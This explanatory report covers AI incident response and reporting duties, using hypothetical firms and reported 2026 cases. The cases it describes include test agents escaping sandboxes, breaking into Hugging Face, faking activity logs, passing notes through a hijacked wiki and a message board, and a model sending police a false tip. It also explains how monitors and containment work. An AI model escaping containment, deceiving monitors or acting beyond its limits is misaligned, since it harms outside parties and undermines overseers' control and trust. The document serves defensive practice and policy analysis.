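In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. It also announced a trial with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier developers. The forum did not say how many items members had shared or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors, but they surveyed public reporting systems and could easily have missed confidential exchanges. Members evidently use the agreement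 to share information, but its effect on safety is unknown.

Companies may be reluctant to share reports because a report can reveal trade secrets and cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust problems. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements deal with both problems, but in May 2026 it was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). If Firm B joins, it should decide in advance who can release a report to other members. It should also remove the researcher's name unless he agrees to share it. The categories leave out problems like Firm A's possible age bias, so Firm A would have to warn its customers directly and tell the base model's maker if the fault came from that model.

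## Handling an incident from detection to recovery

At Firm B, an engineer has reported that a test agent posted on a message board it shouldn't be able to reach. The firm now has to stop the agent, find out what it did and decide when the test can run again. The closest thing to an official procedure is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, a description that fits Firm B well but hardly fits Firm A.

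"Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's term for advanced AI. In the guidance, an "SI agent" is a generative model plus software that lets it use tools and act on its own, so Firm B's existing agents qualify. The label is recent. In May, NIST called the workshop where Turri presented *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) a workshop on "AI Incident Management", but by November it was calling the same event the *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

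### What counts as an incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits may define the task or keep people in control. The actions count even if they affect nobody outside the firm.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The definition therefore excludes an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden orders or acts on a backdoor planted in its training data. The exclusion makes sense because the firm has to shut out the attacker after an attack, but has to fix the model, the task or the test environment when nobody gave the order. Firm B often won't know at first which kind of incident it faces, so its investigators should check what the agent had read before it acted.

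A near-miss only creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Firm B has had a near-miss if its agent only asked on the board for a missing file, but an incident if the agent collected passwords there and used them.

"Significant" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. The model therefore broke at most an implicit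 limit, and the tip ended up in a spam folder.

The NSA's press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which is narrower than the definition in the guidance the agency helped to write. Firm B should use the broader definition because it includes escapes that harmed nobody, which let the firm learn before harm occurs.

### The ten practices

The guidance has ten practices in five stages. The staff and records in the table are Firm B's own choices.

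| Stage | Practice | Who does it at Firm B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Security engineers | Control policy, with test results |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Incident lead | Severity scale, on-call list, drill reports |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | On-call staff | Every alert, with the decision and the reason |
| Detect | 4. Checking and securing the monitors | A team that doesn't run the tests | Share of planted cases that the monitors caught |
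| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Investigators | Sealed copies and a timeline |
| Respond | 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | On-call responder | Who stopped what, and when |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment | Restart panel | Root-cause report and signed restart decision |
| Report | 8–10. Telling affected parties, the government and the public | Incident lead and lawyers | Dated notices |

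### Preparing

The agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. Firm B therefore builds each test machine for a single run and then destroys it, so that one agent can't leave anything behind for the next. Agents may communicate only through channels that the firm intended, and all their network traffic passes through a monitored gateway. Before relying on these controls, the firm has people and AI systems attack them. The agencies would use AI for this only where a stray action couldn't harm a critical system.

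They also recommend a control policy that matches defined events to responses, with automatic enforcement. Firm B's might begin like this:

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| An agent tries to contact an unlisted address | Block the connection and pause the agent |
| Agents exchange messages outside the permitted channel | Pause every agent in the test |
| An agent creates an account or a password | Pause the test and cancel all its credentials |
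| An agent reaches the model weights or the monitoring system | Stop the test and lock the weights |

On the organisational side, the agencies ask for a severity scale, drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and partnerships with external auditors. Drills reveal delays that are hard to spot in a written plan. Suppose Firm B stages a harmless fake escape at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The on-call engineer answers after 12 minutes, spends 25 minutes finding out who can stop the test, and stops it 8 minutes later. Finding the right person takes more than half of the 45 minutes. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) recommend giving every automated identity a human owner and a plan for revoking its access, which would have removed most of that delay.

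### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped a cybersecurity test by exploiting flaws in an internal software service that the test machines were allowed to use. The dates in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, show that staff had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date | What OpenAI staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
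| 26 May (around) | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, signs that somebody had taken administrator control of the service | Took it offline, kept its storage, cancelled credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
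| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

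Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that autonomous agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

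California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. That is partly compatible with the account above, because the alert on 19 July gave no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. The companies established the link the next day by comparing their findings.

Since then, OpenAI has expanded the use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgement after learning what the agents did. A page alone also wouldn't have been enough. On 27 June a tool raised the alarm and responders identified the message board, but they let the agents continue.

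In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Such counts can't be used to rank companies, because a developer that searches its records more thoroughly will usually have more to disclose.

### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic found its most serious cases by reviewing past transcripts. It scanned about 141,000 of them and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs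 of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

Reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 770,000 hours, so people could not have done this search by hand. But the result is less reassuring than the size of the search suggests, because a scan that would catch only 47% of incidents still has a 5% chance of finding all four known ones. Anthropic's team also already knew about those four when it designed the wider search.

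Firm B can check its monitors, as practice 4 requires, by planting fake incidents in the logs. If a monitor catches every one of 59 varied examples, the firm can be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 95% of incidents like them. The firm should also use a different model to review some of the transcripts, since a model may overlook mistakes that it makes itself.

Sometimes an outsider finds the problem first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Someone who read ten of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine, so even a small routine sample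 is worth reading. A sample that small would almost certainly miss behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

### The false police tip: detecting and notifying

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Philadelphia police criticised a two-month delay in being told about the tip. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told police in early October, so the delay includes both the time to detect the incident and the time to report it.

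If "late September" means 21 to 30 September, and "early October" means 1 to 9 October, then:

- time to detect = 65 to 74 days
- time to notify = 1 to 18 days

Detection accounts for 78% of the total delay even on the dates least favourable to this reading. If Anthropic noticed the tip on 25 September and told the police on 2 October, it took 69 days to notice the tip and 7 more to report it.

Monitoring for unexpected activity (practice 3) would have shortened the first delay. An automatic alert whenever an agent submits a form to a real website could have reached somebody on 18 July. The second delay falls under coordination with affected parties (practice 8). Firm B can prepare by writing the notice in advance and naming one person who may send it without waiting for the full investigation. The first message only needs to identify the false submission and give the police someone to call.

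Late detection also lets mistakes accumulate. An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If a monitor had caught the May application, Anthropic could have prevented the rest.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these episodes with three other kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It considers these cases much less severe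 than the earlier break-ins. That is a fair judgement of the damage, but the police tip went unnoticed for longer than OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did.

### Preserving evidence and stopping the agents

An investigation depends on records that somebody decided to keep beforehand. Amazon Web Services lists what its customers often lack, including prompts and answers, model version history and traces of agents' decisions, and warns: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." For each run, Firm B should keep:

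- the exact model version and the instructions it received
- every prompt, answer and tool call, with the time
- every network connection and every credential the agent used
- the name of the person who started the run

Storing the records is cheap, but somebody also has to read them. If each transcript took up 50 kilobytes, 481 million of them would fit in about 24 terabytes. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments behind the company's July incidents, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

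Hoefer notes that the agencies call for tamper-resistant logs. One way to make them is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If an agent alters entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and anyone who checks the chain can detect the change. An agent with enough access could recalculate all the later hashes, so every few minutes Firm B copies the latest one to a separate system that its agents can't reach. Such access is a real risk, because OpenAI's agents eventually obtained credentials belonging to the company's own monitoring tool.

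Firm B now has to handle its message-board report. Switching off a machine can erase what is in its memory, so the firm does this last. The responder first pauses the agents and cuts their network connection, which takes seconds. An investigator then copies the memory and disks, records a hash of each copy, and cancels the agents' credentials before the firm shuts the machines down. If pausing doesn't work, the responder cuts the power and accepts the loss of evidence.

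On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the saved files helped both companies see that they might be looking at the same attack.

Responders also need clear authority to stop a test. Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. All the other actions that OpenAI lists for the agents that afternoon, including creating a new administrator account, began after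 14:40, so a 30-minute rule would probably have prevented them.

Firm B adopts the rule and lets any on-call responder stop a test alone, but a restart needs several people. Ten false alarms a month that each pause a 1,000-chip test for two hours would cost the firm a modest $40,000, at $2 per chip-hour. A single two-hour pause of its 50,000-chip training run would cost $200,000, so the firm may want a second engineer on duty to check those alerts quickly. It still shouldn't extend the 30 minutes to save money.

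A complete shutdown also requires a list of everything that is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work with the model family involved. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. A day later, staff found and shut down another version from the same family. The inventory of weights that Firm B made to prevent theft would also help here.

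### Before work resumes

The restart on 7 July is the clearest failure in OpenAI's account. Responders had rebuilt the compromised service, removed the shared credential and blocked the routes they knew about, but agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Under practice 7, besides fixing known weaknesses, the developer should verify that containment works before the agents run again.

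Firm B puts the same kind of agent in the rebuilt environment, connected only to a fake internet, and counts how often it escapes. If agents escaped from the old environment in 1 of 200 runs, the firm needs about 600 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower. The firm also asks people who didn't build the environment to attack it, because an agent that fails 600 times may not have tried a route that works.

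Rebuilding the machines may not be enough, because the model itself can change during an incident. OpenAI trained some of its research agents during the weeks when the message board and unintended internet access existed. After the rebuild, agents of that kind found a new way to pass notes. OpenAI doesn't say that the training taught them to do so, but Firm B shouldn't ignore the possibility. It can return to a checkpoint from before the incident. Its reinforcement learning cost about $14 million in computing, so repeating the last third would cost nearly $5 million, which is less than it would cost to find out later that the model has learned to evade controls.

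Root-cause analysis should continue past the first thing that went wrong. In the police case, the instructions didn't mention forms. Adding a rule against submitting them would stop an obedient model from sending another tip, but the next problem might be a comment or a phone call. Investigators should also ask why the message could leave at all, which leads to the live internet connection, and why nobody knew, which leads to the monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Monitoring alone would let the first message out, so Firm B should also make its gateway block submissions to real websites.

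The model's behaviour needs an explanation too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The four Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they tended to dismiss evidence to the contrary. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. Firm B should therefore remove impossible tasks from its tests as well as strengthen the tests' containment.

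Outside investigators can check this analysis only as far as their terms allow. For the Hugging Face incident, two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the public has less independent evidence about the warnings in May and June. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

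The investigation ends with an after-action report, which records what failed, when staff knew and what they changed. Hoefer points out that a candid report is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Firm B's lawyers may therefore want vague wording, but the restart panel can't tell from a vague report whether the fault is gone.

The restart should then happen in stages. OpenAI decides separately whether to resume each kind of work. It kept the original cybersecurity test disabled and did not automatically clear even lower-risk ones. It also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to Rep. Casar's office. Firm B's panel could first allow ten agents for a day with someone watching, then 100 for a week, and then all 300. The panel includes someone from security and someone from alignment research, and none of its members is responsible for the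 launch date.

### What NIST found missing

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended NIST's workshop on 14 May. Its report, NIST IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In its summary of 2 November, NIST lists the work still to do:

- updating its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents
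- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users

The summer's incidents support the last item in particular. An outside partner built all four test environments in which Claude models entered real systems, and Anthropic supplied the models. Each company could have assumed the other was watching the network. Firm B's contracts with testing companies should specify who reads the logs, who can stop a test and who calls an affected party.

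In the October guidance, the agencies recommend a severity scale but list severity scores as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore rate the same escape differently, making their reports hard to compare.

Firm A has less guidance to follow, because a ranking tool that marks down older applicants isn't a control incident. In its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, NIST planned separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, but with particular attention to national security and public safety, so guidance on unfair hiring may come later.

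Firm A can still use the same stages. When an employer reports that few applicants over fifty reach the top of the list, the firm saves the rankings and the model version, moves employers back to an earlier version that passed its age test, and tells them which shortlists to review. It then looks for the cause in the training data. Before the corrected tool goes on sale, the firm tests it on 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in age. If age makes no difference, the younger candidate should rank higher in about 1,000 pairs. A result outside roughly 956 to 1,044 would be a reason to keep investigating.

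## Reporting to authorities

Firm B has stopped the agent that posted on a forbidden message board, and Firm A has withdrawn a ranking tool that seems to mark down older applicants. Each firm now has to find out whether it must tell an authority, which one and how soon. That depends mostly on what harm has already been done. Firm B's agent hurt nobody, so the firm probably doesn't have to report the incident. Firm A's fault is less dramatic but may count as a serious incident under European law.

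### Who must hear, and by when

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in force for uses such as hiring; starts 2 December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The Commission's draft form | Authorities must keep it confidential |
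| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (in force) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other listed harm | Harm, chain of events, model, response and cause, on the Commission's template | Authorities must keep it confidential |
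| California, SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, a short plain statement, any link to internal use | Exempt from public-records law |
| New York, RAISE Act (not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | The state's new AI office, DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for imminent danger | The same four items | Exempt from public-records law |
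| Illinois, SB 315 (not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for the most urgent | Check the agency's form | Check the act |
| EU data-protection law, GDPR Article 33 (in force) | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data-protection authority | 72 hours | Type of breach, numbers of people and records, likely effects, remedy | Not published, but the firm must tell the people affected if the risk is high |
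| US Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC (in force) | Cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material to investors | SEC | 4 business days | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact | Public |

Comparing only the number of days is misleading because the reporting periods start at different moments. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. California's 15 days run from discovery, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The SEC's four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it may not unreasonably delay.

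Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due within 15 days at the latest, and that period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

California and New York also allow amended reports. Under the Code of Practice, a developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

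Two of the state regimes are about to start. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and its office may add reporting requirements by regulation. In Illinois, developers must send their reports to two recipients, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

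*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) points out that no general federal law requires a developer to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm. All 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data, but an escaped agent may never touch personal data. In October 2026 a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents. Congress has not made such disclosure a legal duty, so the demand puts political pressure on companies but sets no legal deadline.

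### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

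The word "indirectly" covers systems that only advise people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the example of a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, leaving the employer to consider only the remaining applications. The tool is a cause of the harm even though the employer makes the decision.

"Leads to" has the opposite effect, because it requires harm to have happened. If a model in a power company's control room ignores its operators for an hour before they switch it off, there is no serious incident as long as the power stays on. Even a blackout may not count under the infrastructure heading, because the disruption must be irreversible. The Commission's examples include destroyed equipment that isn't readily available and essential records that can't be restored. Engineers can usually reverse a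 six-hour power cut, so it would probably qualify only if it caused another listed harm, such as an injury.

The Commission proposes to require reports under the fundamental-rights heading only for breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, although the heading doesn't contain the word "serious". This would spare authorities many reports of minor breaches. However, the limit appears only in draft guidance, so a provider that relies on it when deciding not to report takes a risk.

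The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. The Code of Practice partly addresses this mismatch by setting a five-day deadline for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including theft of its weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table lists the conditions for each, taken from the text on Counsel Stack, and applies them to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

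| Kind of incident | Condition | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Must result in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Must cause death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there is no known injury |
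| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Must happen outside a test designed to elicit this, and show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. For example, an agent that broke into a hundred companies would not meet the loss-of-control test if nobody was hurt.

A theft of weights is just as hard to classify as a catastrophic risk, even if it causes a billion-dollar loss and the law counts intangible property. A catastrophic risk must involve the model itself giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control, and none of these happens when a human thief copies a file.

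The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness. It applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If someone steals the weights of a model that can help make weapons, that risk may arise immediately. On a literal reading, though, the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has injured somebody, so the deadline may start too late to prevent the first injury.

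The whistleblower part of the same law uses a wider definition that also includes theft of weights if it causes damage to or loss of property, according to the text on FindLaw. A Firm B employee could therefore have protection for reporting a theft that the firm has no duty to report. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

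California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered much more. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, its definition of a reportable incident included theft or escape of weights, critical failures of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Such an event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur.

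New York's definition also requires death or bodily injury for loss of control and for theft of weights. Illinois modelled its law on the other two, so it probably has similar gaps, but Firm B would need to check the exact wording.

### Why California didn't require a report on Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the law also didn't cover other break-ins disclosed by AI companies this year. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the attack didn't have to be reported because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

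The harm requirement is clear from the text, but the exclusion is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. According to Mission Local, the evaluator METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and a hacking test isn't obviously designed to elicit it.

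The state would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, and the state could reply that the phrase describes exactly this kind of agent, one able to hide the evidence while breaking into another company.

Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so his answer doesn't settle this point. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable description of the law, but it doesn't address the faked logs.

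State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right that the agents acted on their own in the bill's sense, but the state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

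### What OpenAI told Europe

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but warn that future ones may not be.

The main difficulty is that companies often test models before releasing them. Huxiu's legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the reporting rules may therefore not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

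OpenAI's position was weaker than this suggests, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside the unreleased model. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. An unreleased version of a model already on sale could therefore fall under Article 55. The gap is widest for a completely new model, which may well be the laboratory's most capable.

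OpenAI also filed a separate, formal serious incident report that it may not have been required to file. It concerned a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring and used to send each other messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compared the episode with the Act's definition of a serious incident and found no clear match. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

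Hennis suggests two reasons why OpenAI filed anyway. OpenAI had just said that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. It had also signed the Code of Practice, under which reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". These are plausible guesses, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed them.

The Commission wouldn't say when it received OpenAI's incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

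By contrast, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office had received no formal report from OpenAI about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their summer break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. A company that discloses an incident voluntarily may therefore avoid a dispute over whether it had to report it, but it may still have to answer further questions.

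### A theft discovered on Monday at 09:00

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, Firm B discovers that somebody has stolen a compressed version of its model's weights through a slow leak. The thief also took support records naming 3,000 European users. The model significantly helps novices with biological weapons, but nobody is known to have used the stolen copy.

| Duty | Clock starts | Deadline | Does Firm B owe a report? |
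|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law | Monday, 09:00 | Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 | Only if NIS2 covers the firm, for example as a cloud provider |
| Full notification under NIS2 | Monday, 09:00 | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | As above |
| GDPR | Monday, 09:00 | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | Yes, because the user records put people at risk |
| New York and Illinois | When the theft causes an injury | 72 hours later | Not yet |
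| Code of Practice | Monday, 09:00 | Saturday 6 February | Yes, if the firm has signed |
| SEC | When the firm decides the theft is material; say Wednesday 3 February | Tuesday 9 February | Only if its shares are listed |
| California | When the theft causes an injury | 15 days later | Not yet |

If Firm B hasn't signed the Code, Article 55 still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention theft of weights, so the firm's lawyers would have more room to argue that the theft isn't reportable, though it would be unwise to argue this about a model that helps people make biological weapons.

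Oddly, the table shows that Firm B must report the theft to the EU within five days but does not have to report it to California, even if the servers are there. The firm must also report the leak of 3,000 users' details, which is probably less dangerous than the theft. It should call the police and the relevant federal agencies on Monday morning anyway, because they may be able to find the thief before anyone uses the model.

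Now suppose that at 14:00 on Wednesday 10 February, investigators tell Firm B that someone used the stolen copy to make a toxin, which has put a neighbour in hospital. The theft has resulted in bodily injury, so the state clocks start:

- If more people are in imminent danger, the firm must tell a suitable authority by 14:00 on Thursday 11 February.
- Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 14:00 on Saturday 13 February.
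- Its report to California is due by Thursday 25 February.

Firm B should file the 72-hour reports on Friday instead of counting on extra time for the weekend. It should also update the AI Office at once, because it said in its first report that nobody was hurt. If it sent that report on Friday 5 February, its next regular update would not be due until 5 March.

Firm B doesn't need to follow such a timetable for its message-board case, which caused none of the listed harms. The state laws don't apply either, unless the agent was deceiving the firm in a way that increased catastrophic risk. If Firm B has signed the Code, it should still account for the near-miss in its own risk assessment.

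### Firm A's two-day problem

Firm A's reporting duty begins only with the postponed high-risk rules, although the *Article 73* page still gives August 2026 as its start date.

On Monday 6 March 2028, a French employer notices that hardly any applicants over fifty reach the top of its shortlist. Deployers must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, so the employer tells the provider, Firm A, on Tuesday. That day Firm A repeats its age test with paired CVs, and the younger candidate ranks higher in 1,300 of the 2,000 pairs.

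The Commission's example of a reportable hiring tool is one that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. EU law also bans age discrimination in hiring, and Firm A's tool has ranked thousands of people, so Firm A should assume that this fault is reportable too. Given the test result, there is at least a reasonable likelihood that the tool caused the harm, so Firm A should report it immediately. If the reporting period began when the employer noticed, the deadline is Tuesday 21 March.

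However, the limit may be only two days if the same unlawful practice harms applicants in three EU countries at once, because that may count as a "widespread infringement". If the two days run from the employer's discovery, they end on Wednesday 8 March, the day after Firm A heard. This rule may not apply, because it protects "collective interests" and the Commission's examples are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. Since the law allows an incomplete first report, Firm A can send one on Wednesday without having to settle whether the rule applies. It sends the report to the authority in each country where the harm occurred.

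A provider must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates and changes to log files as examples. Firm A wants to move employers back to an earlier version quickly, since older applicants may miss out on jobs each day it delays. It should save an exact copy of the faulty model and its logs, tell the authorities what it is about to do, and then make the switch. The rule doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

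If Firm A had first sold this version before the December 2027 deadline, the exception for older systems would cover it and the firm would not have to file a report. The applicants would suffer the same harm, but the authorities might never hear about it.

### Near-misses and the fear of candour

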